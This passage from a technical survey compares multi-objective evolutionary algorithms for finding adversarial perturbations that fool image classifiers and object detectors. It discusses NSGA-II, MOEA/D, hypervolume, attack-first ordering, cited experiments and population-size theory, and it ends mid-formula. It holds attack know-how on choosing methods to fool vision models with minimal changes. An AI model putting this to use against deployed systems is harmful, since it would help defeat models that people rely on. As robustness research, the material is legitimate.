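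For attacks, however, most of a high hypervolume can come from the region where the attack fails. Of the 254 in the example, 223.5 lies where the margin is above zero, meaning the model still gives the right answer. A search that returned only D, which fools the model with 90 changed pixels, would score 195. A search that returned only A, B and C would score higher, at 197.5, even though it never fooled the model. Replacing negative margins with zero widens this gap, because D's score falls to 182 while the other stays the same.

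The ranking also depends on the reference point. With a limit of 400 pixels instead of 350, the three failures score 227.5 and D scores 232.5, which reverses their order. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to this choice. It sets the reference point by adding a tenth of each objective's range to that objective's worst value on the front, which here gives 0.70 and 330 pixels. A candidate beyond the reference point adds nothing to the hypervolume, so E would not count if the limit were 250 pixels. Hypervolumes from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same objectives, images and reference point.

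Setting the reference margin to zero makes only successful attacks count, but it distorts the score in another way. With a limit of 350 pixels, D alone would score 13 and E alone 20, even though both fool the model and E changes more than three times as many pixels. Reporting the attack success rate together with the smallest successful change for each image is more informative.

Some algorithms also use hypervolume to decide which candidates survive. They discard the candidate whose removal reduces the total least. In the example, removing A reduces the total by 1.0, B by 7.5, C by 12.5, E by 17.5 and D by 31.5, so such an algorithm would drop A, whereas NSGA-II drops B. Dropping A seems sensible for an attack, because the attacker already has the unaltered photograph. The main drawback is that hypervolume takes much longer to compute as the number of objectives grows.

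### MOEA/D: many searches side by side

*MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) instead splits the problem into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weights on the objectives, and keeps one candidate for each. One subproblem might put most of its weight on the margin, the next slightly less, and so on, until the last puts all of its weight on the number of changed pixels.

The most common way to combine the objectives is the Tchebycheff formula. For a candidate *x* with objective values *f*ᵢ(*x*), it gives

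*g*(*x*) = max over *i* of λᵢ |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *z*ᵢ|,

where the weights λᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1, and *z*ᵢ is the lowest value found so far for objective *i*. The formula measures how far the candidate falls short of the best known value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and takes the largest result. The subproblem prefers the candidate with the lowest *g*. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can reach every point of the Pareto front with a suitable choice of weights.

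The objectives first need a common scale. In the example, adding 0.40 to each margin and dividing each pixel count by 300 makes both objectives run from 0 to 1 along the first front, so *z*ᵢ is zero for both. D then has a margin shortfall of 0.35 and a pixel shortfall of 0.30. With equal weights, these become 0.175 and 0.150, and D's score is the larger, 0.175. The table gives the scores for five evenly spaced sets of weights.

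| Weight on margin | Weight on pixels | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.300 | 1.000 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.750 | C |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.500 | D |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.263 | 0.250 | E |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.000 | E |

E is the best solution for two subproblems and B for none. B would be best only if the weight on the margin were around 0.05. Evenly spaced weights therefore don't always give evenly spaced attacks.

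Without the common scale, four of the five subproblems would settle on A, the unaltered photograph, because a difference of 10 pixels would outweigh any possible difference in margin unless the weight on the margin were above about 0.91. Zhang and Li saw a milder form of this effect on two test problems whose objectives had different ranges. Rescaling the objectives spread the candidates much more evenly.

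MOEA/D does not solve the subproblems separately. Two subproblems with similar weights usually have similar solutions, so the algorithm gives each one a neighbourhood of those with the closest weights. It then goes through the subproblems in turn:

1. Pick two candidates from the neighbourhood and breed a child from them.
2. Evaluate the child, and update *z* if the child has the lowest value yet on any objective.
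3. For each subproblem in the neighbourhood, replace the current candidate if the child has a lower *g*.
4. Add the child to a separate store if nothing there dominates it, and delete everything in the store that the child dominates.

Suppose a child of C and D has a margin of −0.07 and 95 changed pixels. With equal weights it scores 0.165, against 0.175 for D, so it replaces D in the population even though D is still the smallest successful attack. The separate store keeps both, because the child changes five more pixels than D and so does not dominate it. Zhang and Li treat this store as optional and left it out when they compared their algorithm with NSGA-II. An attacker looking for the smallest change has good reason to include the store.

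If the neighbourhood is very small, the two parents are nearly alike and the child adds little. Parents from a very large neighbourhood may suit such different trade-offs that their child suits neither. Suzuki and colleagues use neighbourhoods of 10 in their image attacks. They pick parents from the neighbourhood with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from the whole population. They also let each child replace at most one candidate, so that one good child can't fill the population with copies of itself.

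In Zhang and Li's tests, MOEA/D and NSGA-II found about equally good fronts on two-objective problems with the same number of evaluations. MOEA/D took about half the computing time because it does not sort the population into fronts. That saving matters less in an attack, where most of the time is usually spent waiting for the model's outputs. With three objectives, MOEA/D found better fronts than NSGA-II.

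### Three or more objectives

Extra objectives make both parts of NSGA-II's selection less effective. A third objective can turn a dominated candidate into an undominated one. In the example, C dominates F, but F would join the first front if the attack also minimised the largest change to any pixel and F did better than C on that objective. As objectives accumulate, most of the pool can end up in the first front, and sorting into fronts no longer separates good candidates from bad.

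Crowding distance, which then decides most of the selection, also becomes less reliable. With two objectives, sorting a front by margin gives the reverse of the order by pixels, so a candidate has the same two neighbours in both. With three, its neighbours on one objective may be far away on the others, so the sum of the gaps no longer measures how crowded that part of the front is. Zheng and Doerr cite a proof that on a simple test problem with three or more objectives, NSGA-II cannot find the whole Pareto front in reasonable time and has difficulty even approximating it.

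Deb and Jain (2014), in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm*, designed NSGA-III for problems with four or more objectives. It still sorts the pool into fronts, but it replaces crowding distance with a set of user-supplied reference points spread over the possible trade-offs. The algorithm fills the last places with candidates near the points that have the fewest candidates so far. These points are unrelated to the reference point for hypervolume. On the same simple test problem, NSGA-III does not have NSGA-II's difficulties, at least with three objectives.

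Doan and colleagues used NSGA-II with three objectives, which were to keep the perturbation small, greatly reduce the detector's performance, and place the perturbation far from the objects in the picture. The attacks they found are real, but the fronts may be missing trade-offs that another algorithm would have kept.

### Fronts and archives kept for variety

A front holds a variety of trade-offs, which is not the same as a variety of attacks. Suppose three altered copies of a photograph all fool the model:

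| Where the change is | Margin | Changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.05 | 90 |
| Fur | −0.04 | 120 |
| Eyes | −0.02 | 200 |

The background attack dominates the other two, so a front includes only that one. A tester might still want all three, because they could point to different weaknesses, and a repair that stops the background attack might not stop the others.

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of varied attacks. The researcher first divides the possible attacks into cells by some feature, such as the part of the image that changes or the wrong label that the model gives. The search then keeps the best candidate found for each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, so an attack that changes the eye stays in the archive even if an attack that changes the background is better. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of search to evolve meaningless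 images that networks assigned to familiar classes. For each class, their archive kept the image that the network assigned to it with the most confidence. A mutated copy of one class's image could replace another class's image if the network assigned the copy to that other class with more confidence.

Solutions in such an archive don't always trade one objective off against the other. The fur attack is worse than the background attack on both objectives, and the archive keeps it only because it is different. An archive can also drop a solution that a front would keep. If C and D both change the fur, an archive that ranks candidates by margin keeps only D, even though C changes fewer pixels. The best candidate in a cell may also still fail to fool the model.

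Many papers also use the word "archive" for a store of undominated candidates, like the one in MOEA/D. That kind of archive would delete the fur and eye attacks as soon as the background attack was added.

Deb and colleagues mention that NSGA-II could measure crowding on the inputs instead of the objective values, although they did not do so in their tests. For an image attack, this would favour perturbations that differ in where and how they change the picture. It would help to separate two attacks with the same margin and pixel count, which are identical under the usual crowding distance. But the algorithm uses crowding only within a front, after sorting by dominance, so it would still rank the fur and eye attacks below the background attack and discard them among the first.

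## Pareto ranking compared with weights, limits and attack-first ordering

An attacker who needs only one adversarial example may not need a whole Pareto front. Simpler methods can handle the same two goals by adding them up with weights, by limiting the amount of change and optimising only for success, or by putting success first and quality second.

### Four ways to choose from the same candidates

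Write *m* for a candidate's margin and *d* for the size of its perturbation, both of which the attacker wants to be low.

- Weighted sum: minimise *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *d*, for some weight *w* between 0 and 1.
- Fixed limit: minimise *m* among the candidates with *d* ≤ *L*, for some limit *L*.
- Pareto ranking: keep every undominated candidate.
- Attack-first ordering: rank every candidate that fools the model above every candidate that does not. Among those that fool it, prefer the lower *d*. Among those that fail, prefer the lower *m*.

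The five undominated candidates from the NSGA-II example show how the methods' results differ. Their margins and numbers of changed pixels were A (0.60, 0), B (0.35, 10), C (0.10, 40), D (−0.05, 90) and E (−0.40, 300). For the weighted sum, both objectives again range from 0 to 1.

| Approach | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 on the margin | C, which fails |
| Weighted sum | 0.6 on the margin | D |
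| Weighted sum | 0.7 on the margin | E |
| Fixed limit | 50 pixels | C, which fails |
| Fixed limit | 100 pixels | D |
| Fixed limit | 350 pixels | E |
| Pareto ranking | none | A, B, C, D and E |
| Attack-first ordering | none | D |

D is the smallest successful attack. The weighted sum selects it only for weights between about 0.53 and 0.67, and the fixed limit selects it only when set between 90 and 299 pixels. An attacker does not know these ranges in advance. Attack-first ordering selects D without needing a weight or limit, and Pareto ranking returns it along with four others.

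The table makes the choice look easier than it is because all the candidates already exist. A real search applies its rule in every generation to decide which candidates to breed from, so the rule also affects which candidates the search finds.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

A weighted sum can miss a good trade-off even if the attacker tries every possible weight. Suppose both objectives are minimized and three candidates have the values (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). None dominates another. With weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second, their weighted sums are 10(1 − *w*), 6 and 10*w*. The first and last sums always add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and the middle candidate never has the lowest sum.

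The Tchebycheff formula, which uses the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum, does select the middle candidate. With equal weights and a best known value of zero on each objective, the three candidates score 5, 3 and 5, and the lowest score is best. A fixed limit of 6 on the second objective also selects the middle candidate, because it has the lowest value on the first objective among the candidates within the limit.

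A weighted sum can select a point only if no straight line between other achievable points passes below it. The middle candidate, (6, 6), fails this condition because the line from (0, 10) to (10, 0) passes through (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected a middle candidate at (4, 4). If the whole front bulges away from the ideal corner, a weighted sum finds only the two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out.

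*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the theory for both limits and weights. Every undominated candidate is the best one when the limit on the restricted objective equals that candidate's own value. An undominated candidate is guaranteed to be the best under some set of weights only if the front has no inward bends. De Weer and colleagues found bends and gaps when they optimised load-bearing structures, although studies in that field often report smooth fronts. The front for a neural network isn't guaranteed to be smooth either. Both results also assume that the search finds the best candidate for each limit or set of weights, which an evolutionary search may not do.

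A fixed limit can leave no candidates if it is too strict, and it has no effect if it is too loose. When the limit is on the amount of change, the unaltered input always satisfies it, so at least one candidate remains, but it may not be a successful attack.

Missing a trade-off could hurt an attacker. In the example with five candidates, the line from C to E passes through 118 pixels at D's margin. D changes 90 pixels, which puts it below the line, so some weights select it. If D changed 120 pixels, it would be above the line and no weights would select it. As the attacker raised the weight on the margin, the choice would then switch directly from C, which fails, to E, which changes 300 pixels.

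Replacing negative margins with zero also removes this problem, because a large enough weight on the margin then always selects the smallest successful attack. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves more generally that if a candidate is best on one objective, with ties settled by the next, some weights select it. In the example with three candidates, suppose the first number is the margin after this replacement. Then (0, 10) is the smallest successful attack, and any weight above 0.5 on the margin selects it. The candidate that the weighted sum misses fails to fool the model.

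The geometric objection to weights is therefore weaker for attacks than in general. It still matters to testers who want to see the whole curve or must balance two kinds of quality, such as the number of changed pixels and how much each one changes. For other testers, finding a weight that works is the harder problem.

### How sensitive an attack is to its weight

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried five weights with seven search methods. Their attacks maximise

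−log *p* − α‖δ‖²,

where *p* is the probability of the correct class, ‖δ‖ is the *l*₂ size of the perturbation and α is the weight on size. They also limit how far any colour value can move, so the attack combines a weight with a fixed limit. Each search had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 rounds.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a genetic algorithm and SHADE, a version of differential evolution that adjusts its own settings. The limit is 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels. RMSE is the average for successful attacks, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1.

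| Weight on size | Genetic algorithm: success | Genetic algorithm: RMSE | SHADE: success | SHADE: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.14% | 0.111 | 55.84% | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 97.40% | 0.112 | 89.61% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 92.21% | 0.111 | 76.62% | 0.101 |
| 10 | 75.32% | 0.106 | 72.73% | 0.082 |
| 100 | 63.64% | 0.101 | 71.43% | 0.084 |

The results for a weight of zero look unreliable, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that a small penalty on size makes the attack far more successful. Zarzecki and Arabas accept that finding and suggest that a moderate weight pulls the population towards perturbations that are both effective and small. With a weight of zero, however, every success on CIFAR-10 came in the first round, for all seven methods. It would be strange if 500 rounds of searching never turned a failure into a success, so those runs probably stopped early. If so, 57.14% is roughly the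 success rate of random starting noise.

As the weight rises through the other four values, from 0.1 to 100, the genetic algorithm loses a third of its successes, but the average successful perturbation shrinks by only 10%. Even the smallest average RMSE is not far below that of the random noise the search started with, which is about 0.115 for noise spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. The trade-off is better for SHADE, whose success rate falls by 17 percentage points between weights of 0.1 and 10 while its perturbations shrink by 30%.

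A large weight hurts the attack because slightly reducing the noise improves the score more than fooling the model does. The published formula squares the perturbation size ‖δ‖, but the scores that Zarzecki and Arabas report fit the unsquared value, which is about 5.6 for the genetic algorithm's successful attacks at a weight of 100. Shrinking such a perturbation by 1% would then improve the score by 5.6, while cutting the probability of the correct class from 50% to 1% would improve it by only 3.9. At a weight of 0.1, removing the whole perturbation would improve the score by only about 0.6.

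A weight that works in one setting may not work in another. When the limit was 0.1 instead of 0.2, the genetic algorithm did best at a weight of 1, with 81.82% success compared with 61.04% at a weight of 0.1. The weight made little difference to ordinary differential evolution, whose success rate stayed between 72% and 75% for all four non-zero weights at the 0.2 limit. Small differences may also be due to chance. All the CIFAR-10 success rates are multiples of 1/77, which suggests 77 test images, so the gap between 97.40% and 92.21% would be four images.

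Zarzecki and Arabas did not test a Pareto search. Chen and Li (2022), in *The Weights can be Harmful*, compared Pareto and weighted searches, but on software engineering problems rather than attacks. They assumed that the user knows the right weights, which should favour a weighted search. They ran NSGA-II and MOEA/D without the weights, then used the weights to pick one solution from the front. Across 604 comparisons, the Pareto search was significantly better in up to 77% of cases when it had enough time, but the weighted search reached solutions of moderate quality sooner.

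A Pareto search can do better on a weighted score than a search guided by that score. According to Chen and Li, this is because a weighted score ranks nearly every pair of candidates, so the search quickly discards those with poor scores, including some that could have led to better ones. A Pareto search keeps more of these candidates because they are undominated.

Two of Chen and Li's other findings weaken this evidence for Pareto ranking in attacks. The advantage was often smallest when the weights were lopsided, such as 0.1 and 0.9. An attacker's preferences are usually lopsided, because a failed attack is of little use however small the change. The advantage also depended on having enough evaluations, which a black-box attacker may not have.

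### Success first, quality second

Williams and Li (2023) used attack-first ordering in SA-MOO, the attack they present in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*. SA-MOO changes a small number of pixels, and each colour value in those pixels moves a full step up, a full step down or not at all. A smaller *l*₂ size therefore means fewer changed values, so one quality objective covers both the size and the extent of the change. SA-MOO uses a population of only two candidates.

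SA-MOO sorts candidates into fronts as NSGA-II does, but replaces ordinary dominance with the attack-first rule. This rule leaves no trade-offs to choose from, although Williams and Li describe the result as a search for a set of them. Whether one, both or neither of two candidates fools the model, the rule decides between them with a single comparison, so one always wins unless they tie exactly.

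The rule orders the seven candidates in the NSGA-II example as D, E, G, C, F, B, A when the pixel count is used as the size. Each "front" has one member, so SA-MOO is closer to a single-objective search than its name suggests, and it returns one best attack.

To test the rule, Williams and Li ran the same algorithm with ordinary dominance. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 1,000 queries per attack, and tried five target classes per image in the targeted attacks. Two of the models had been hardened by training on adversarial examples.

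| Model | Kind of attack | Success, attack-first | Success, ordinary dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model 1 | targeted | 44.20% | 8.60% |
| Hardened model 2 | targeted | 39.10% | 8.80% |
| Standard model | targeted | 83.30% | 8.40% |
| Hardened model 1 | untargeted | 84.40% | 82.50% |
| Hardened model 2 | untargeted | 76.90% | 74.00% |
| Standard model | untargeted | 85.40% | 84.30% |

The paper's caption for the hardened models swaps targeted and untargeted attacks. According to the text, ordinary dominance did badly on targeted attacks and about as well on untargeted ones, which matches the table above and the paper's labels for the standard model.

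The tiny population probably explains much of the collapse. If a child comes closer to the target class but changes one more colour value than its parent, ordinary dominance ranks neither above the other. With room for only two candidates, the search can easily keep one that has changed little and lose the one that was making progress. A targeted attack usually needs many such steps, while an untargeted attack may need only a few. Suzuki and colleagues used populations of 500, which have room for both kinds of candidate. The experiment is good evidence against ordinary dominance in a very small population, but weak evidence about larger ones.

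Another comparison suggests that the ordering matters more than the population. Williams and Li adapted Sparse-RS, an existing random search that keeps a single candidate, to use the attack-first rule. The adapted version had targeted success rates of 44.20% and 39.10% on the hardened models, the same as SA-MOO, but SA-MOO changed fewer pixels, about 18 against 21 on the first of these models.

Ordinary dominance did not make up for its failures with smaller changes. On the first hardened model, its successful targeted attacks changed 23.5 pixels on average, close to the 24 that every candidate starts with. In untargeted attacks on four ImageNet models without other defences, the attack-first rule produced perturbations 33% to 43% smaller in *l*₂ size than ordinary dominance did. Its success rate was almost the same on three models and 11 percentage points higher on the fourth.

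One weakness of the attack-first rule is that it ranks every near miss below any successful attack. A copy with 30 changed pixels and a margin of 0.01 would rank below E, which has 300, even though changing one more pixel might make that copy a far better attack. A Pareto search would keep both. The attack-first rule also ignores the size of the changes until the first success, so a search that starts with large changes may need many queries to reduce them later.

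### Five algorithms on the same photographs

*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) compares one single-objective search with four multi-objective algorithms. The single-objective search uses only the model's confidence. The other four (NSGA-II, NSGA-III, MOEA/D and AGE-MOEA, a relative of NSGA-II) also minimise the number of changed pixels. All five produce new candidates in the same way, so they differ mainly in how they choose survivors.

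The team at Delft University of Technology used 150 ImageNet photographs to attack five well-known image classifiers and repeated each attack ten times, for 37,500 runs in total. For each multi-objective run, they selected the successful attack that changed the fewest pixels.

The single-objective search fooled the models most often, and the difference from the other four was statistically significant. MOEA/D matched its median success rate of 100% but failed on more of the difficult images. NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels, the single-objective search came second and MOEA/D changed by far the most. On one photograph of a spaniel, the successful attacks changed these numbers of pixels, out of 50,176:

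| Algorithm | Changed pixels |
|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 16 |
| NSGA-III | 20 |
| Single-objective | 28 |
| AGE-MOEA | 48 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 |

The single-objective search changes surprisingly few pixels, given that its objective does not include the number of pixels changed. The likely reason is that unnecessary changes have little time to accumulate. Each candidate is a list of changed pixels that starts short and grows by small random additions, and the run ends 20 generations after the first success. An attack that starts with noise on every pixel would not have this advantage.

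The multi-objective algorithms may also be able to do better than they did under this stopping rule. With a population of 20, they had only about 400 evaluations after the first success to find a smaller attack. This could be one reason for MOEA/D's poor result. Some of its subproblems give most of the weight to fooling the model and can keep adding pixels, while those that give more weight to changing few pixels may not succeed before the run ends.

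NSGA-II and MOEA/D had the same two objectives, yet one changed the most pixels and the other the fewest. Adding a quality objective therefore doesn't guarantee better quality, at least in short runs. The single-objective search is a strong baseline, especially since an attacker can undo unnecessary changes afterwards.

### A limit that tightens during the search

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* turns the fixed limit into a penalty. The attack looks for one perturbation δ that works on many images, and maximises

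*r* − λ × max(0, ‖δ‖ − *L*),

where *r* measures how often the model misclassifies the altered images, *L* is the limit and λ sets how much each unit above the limit costs. A perturbation within the limit pays nothing, so the search has no reason to shrink it further at the expense of success. One slightly above the limit loses a few points but stays in the running, whereas a strict limit would reject it.

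The limit falls from 85 to 35 over the run and is about 55 halfway through. With a moving limit, when the search copied its best candidate unchanged into each new generation, a large perturbation from the first generation remained the highest-scoring candidate for the whole run because its smaller offspring never scored better. The paper solved this by no longer copying the best candidate, so every generation consists of new offspring.

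After 64 generations, the perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%, with a mean square error below 50, or an RMSE of about 7 brightness levels. The paper compares this with an evolutionary attack from 2024 that took 1,408 generations to reduce accuracy to 44.6%, with an RMSE of about 20. The new perturbation also reduced accuracy on two models that the search had never queried, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, which has a different architecture.

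This large improvement isn't evidence that a penalty beats Pareto ranking. *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (2024) tested both a Pareto version and a single-objective version with a limit, and credits the version with a limit. The 2026 paper contradicts itself on which version did better and does not say which one produced the 44.6%. It also changed the number format, the mutation and crossover schedules, and the step that resets pixels to zero, so the gain could come from any of these changes.

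The paper's argument for a limit is more convincing than its comparison. If the attacker already knows how much change is acceptable, candidates far above that amount are useless, and a search that keeps them on its front wastes evaluations.

### When each approach suits

Attack-first ordering is usually the best fit for an attacker who wants one adversarial example with as little change as possible. It needs no weight or limit, and it worked in SA-MOO with two candidates and 1,000 queries. A fixed limit suits benchmarks, because success rates are comparable only at the same limit. It also suits settings where someone has already decided how much change is acceptable.

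A weighted sum is harder to justify because few attackers have a sound basis for deciding how much quality to give up for a given gain in success. It can still be useful when queries are scarce, provided the attacker puts both objectives on a common scale, replaces negative margins with zero and tries several weights.

Testers may not need Pareto ranking either, even if they want success rates for a range of limits. They can run an attack-first search on each image and record the smallest successful change. If that change is 50 pixels or fewer for 40 of 100 images, the success rate at a limit of 50 pixels is 40%, and the same records give the rate at every other limit. These rates are lower bounds, because a better search might find smaller successful changes.

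Pareto ranking is most useful when success is a matter of degree. A speech attack can cause two wrong words or twenty, an attack on an object detector can hide one car or five, and a universal perturbation can fool a model on 30% of images or 60%. Attack-first ordering would need an arbitrary threshold for success in these cases. Pareto ranking also suits attacks with two conflicting measures of quality, since a tester may want to compare a few bright specks with a faint texture to decide which is less noticeable. Pareto ranking needs a population large enough to cover the front, and a separate store for successful attacks.

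## Population size, crossover and mutation

An attacker with a limited number of queries has to decide how many candidates to keep and how to generate new ones from them. Mathematicians have precise results for NSGA-II on artificial problems much simpler than attacking an image. Experiments with real attacks are fewer, and each covers a narrow range of settings.

### How large a population NSGA-II needs

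The simplest test problem is OneMinMax. A candidate is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and the two objectives are to maximize the number of zeros and the number of ones. Each added one replaces a zero, so no string dominates another, and the Pareto front has *n* + 1 points, or 101 for a 100-bit string. The search only has to find and keep one candidate for each point.

Zheng and Doerr prove that NSGA-II never loses a point of this front if its population is at least four times the size of the front, here 404 candidates. The proof uses the crowding distance. When NSGA-II sorts candidates by the first objective, those with the same number of ones are adjacent. Only the first and last of such a group have a neighbour with a different value, so the others get a gap of zero. Sorting by the second objective can give two more members of the group a positive gap. At most four candidates per point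 therefore have a crowding distance above zero, and a population of 404 has room for all of them. Later work lowered the requirement to 202 by making the second sort the exact reverse of the first.

If 404 candidates each produce one child by mutation, the expected time to cover all 101 points is at most about 4,800 generations, or 1.9 million evaluations, according to Zheng and Doerr's formula. Typical runs may be much shorter.

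A population of 101 is just large enough to cover the front, but NSGA-II cannot keep every point covered. Suppose every point has one candidate. After mutation, about two thirds of the points have exactly two candidates in the pool of 202, and these 135 or so candidates all tie on crowding distance. NSGA-II has to discard at least 34 of them at random, which on average leaves about four points with no candidate. Zheng and Doerr prove that a fixed share of the front then stays uncovered for a number of generations that grows exponentially with *n*.

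In the experiments, the population missed about 20% of the front on OneMinMax and about 40% on LeadingOnesTrailingZeroes, where the objectives count the unbroken run of ones at the start of the string and of zeros at its end. On a front of 101 points, that would be about 20 and 40 missing points. No gap was longer than six points. A population twice the size of the front covered everything on both problems, while one and a half times the size was enough only for OneMinMax.

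On these problems, a population larger than necessary uses more evaluations without any benefit. Doerr and Qu (2022) prove in *From Understanding the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-II* that a larger population does not reduce the number of generations, because progress depends on the few candidates at the outer ends of the part of the front already found, and their number hardly grows with the population. In Zheng and Doerr's tests, doubling the population from four to eight times the size of the front almost doubled the number of evaluations. An oversized population is often less of a problem in single-objective searches, where it can reduce the number of generations enough to offset the extra evaluations in each one.

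An attacker rarely knows the size of the Pareto front, so an algorithm that tolerates a poorly chosen population size is useful. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) shows that SPEA2, another algorithm based on Pareto dominance, is less sensitive to population size than NSGA-II on the same kind of test problems. SPEA2 needs more computing time to select survivors, but no extra evaluations.

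### Small populations and extra objectives

When the front is too large to cover, the next best result is a population spread evenly along it. In *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, Zheng and Doerr (2022) compared the spread achieved by standard NSGA-II with that of a version that recalculates crowding distances after each removal. They used OneMinMax with 601 bits, which has 602 front points, and measured the longest distance between neighbouring covered points. A distance of 1 means that no points are missing.

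| Population | Best possible | Standard NSGA-II | With recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 3 | about 8 | 3 |
| 151 | 5 | about 15 | 5 or 6 |
| 76 | 9 | about 26 | 11 (median) |

For the recalculating version, they also prove that the distance eventually stays at or below 2*n*/(*N* − 3), where *N* is the population size, as long as this bound is at least 1. With 26 candidates on the front of 101 points, the guaranteed distance is at most 8, compared with 4 under perfect spacing. Recalculation needs no extra queries.

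With three or more objectives, a larger population is no cure. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, prove that NSGA-II misses a fixed share of the front for an exponential time even if its population is many times larger than the front. Their test problem with four objectives splits the string into halves and counts the zeros and ones in each half. They give an example with 400 bits and five candidates:

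| Candidate | Zeros, first half | Ones, first half | Zeros, second half | Ones, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q are almost the same, as are R and S, while T is far from all of them, so a sensible measure of crowding would protect T. NSGA-II would instead discard T first. On each objective taken separately, T falls between two candidates whose values are only 2 apart, so its crowding distance is about 0.08, while every other candidate has a distance of at least 3.9.

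Extra objectives also enlarge the front. With 100 bits, it grows from 101 points for two objectives to 2,601 for four. The SPEA2 paper mentions a newer tie-breaking rule for NSGA-II as a possible remedy, though the rule makes the algorithm more complicated.

### When crossover helps

Crossover helps little on OneMinMax, where changing one bit at a time is enough. OneJumpZeroJump is harder because it puts a gap before each end of the front. With 100 bits and a gap of size 2, the front consists of the strings with 0, 2 to 98, or 100 ones. A string with 99 ones scores badly on both objectives, and NSGA-II discards it. To get from 98 ones to 100, the search has to change both remaining zeros at once.

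Mutation that flips exactly one bit can never change two zeros to ones in a single step. The usual alternative flips each of the *n* bits independently with a probability of 1/*n*. With 100 bits, it has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of flipping two particular zeros and nothing else. It also returns an exact copy of the parent 37% of the time, which would waste a query in an attack unless the attacker skips candidates already tested.

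Two parents that each have 98 ones, with their zeros in different places, differ in four positions. If a child takes each bit from either parent with equal chance, it gets a one in all four positions with probability 1/16. Mutation then leaves the child unchanged 37% of the time, so about 1 child in 44 reaches the end of the front. The search first has to produce two such parents, keep both and happen to pair them.

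*Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Doerr and Qu, 2023) proves that crossover makes NSGA-II faster on this problem when the gap is large enough. Its experiments show a benefit even for a gap of 2. The table gives the average number of evaluations needed to cover the front.

| Bits | Population | Without crossover | With crossover | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98 | 247,617 | 190,577 | 1.3 times |
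| 50 | 196 | 416,284 | 147,921 | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 198 | 2,411,383 | 1,954,681 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 396 | 3,858,084 | 1,322,046 | 2.9 times |

Each average comes from ten runs, with a standard deviation of 50% to 80% of the mean. The smaller speed-ups could therefore be due to chance, but the larger ones probably are not.

Doubling the population increased the computation needed for the search by 60% to 70% without crossover, but reduced it with crossover. Doerr and Qu suspect that a larger population holds more candidates close to the gap, which makes it easier to keep parents that differ. The best population size therefore depends on whether the search uses crossover.

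*On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) proves that crossover can also greatly speed up NSGA-III on problems with many objectives. But problems with gaps suit crossover unusually well. Doerr and Qu describe an older problem that researchers built to show the benefit of combining good segments from different parents. A simple search that improved one candidate through random changes solved it about ten times faster than a genetic algorithm with crossover.

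### Why the proofs do not transfer to images

The rule of four candidates per front point requires knowing the size of the front. In an attack on a 32 by 32 pixel image that minimises the margin and the number of changed pixels, the front can have up to 1,025 points, because 0 to 1,024 pixels can change, so the rule could require 4,100 candidates. For a photograph of 50,176 pixels, it could require about 200,000, and evaluating one generation would take more queries than most attacks use in total. If the size of the change is a continuous number such as *l*₂, the front can be larger still. The real front may be much smaller, but nobody knows its size beforehand.

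On OneMinMax, every random string is already on the Pareto front, so the search only has to spread solutions along it. An image attack starts far from the front, and most of the search goes into getting closer. Flipping one bit in OneMinMax also moves a string to a neighbouring point on the front, whereas most random changes to a photograph barely affect the classifier's margin.

The theorems also count the evaluations needed to cover the whole front, while an attacker usually wants only the smallest successful change. The share of the front covered matters less to the attacker than whether it includes that change. The results on crossover depend on a gap of known width between good candidates. A neural network may have such gaps, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same regular shape.

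### The main breeding operators

GenAttack's crossover takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, so it can only recombine existing values. Many attacks instead use operators designed for continuous numbers, which can produce new values.

Differential evolution uses the differences between candidates as its steps. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on object detectors for aerial and satellite images, uses this version:

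*v* = *a* + *F* × (*best* − *x*) + *F* × (*b* − *c*),

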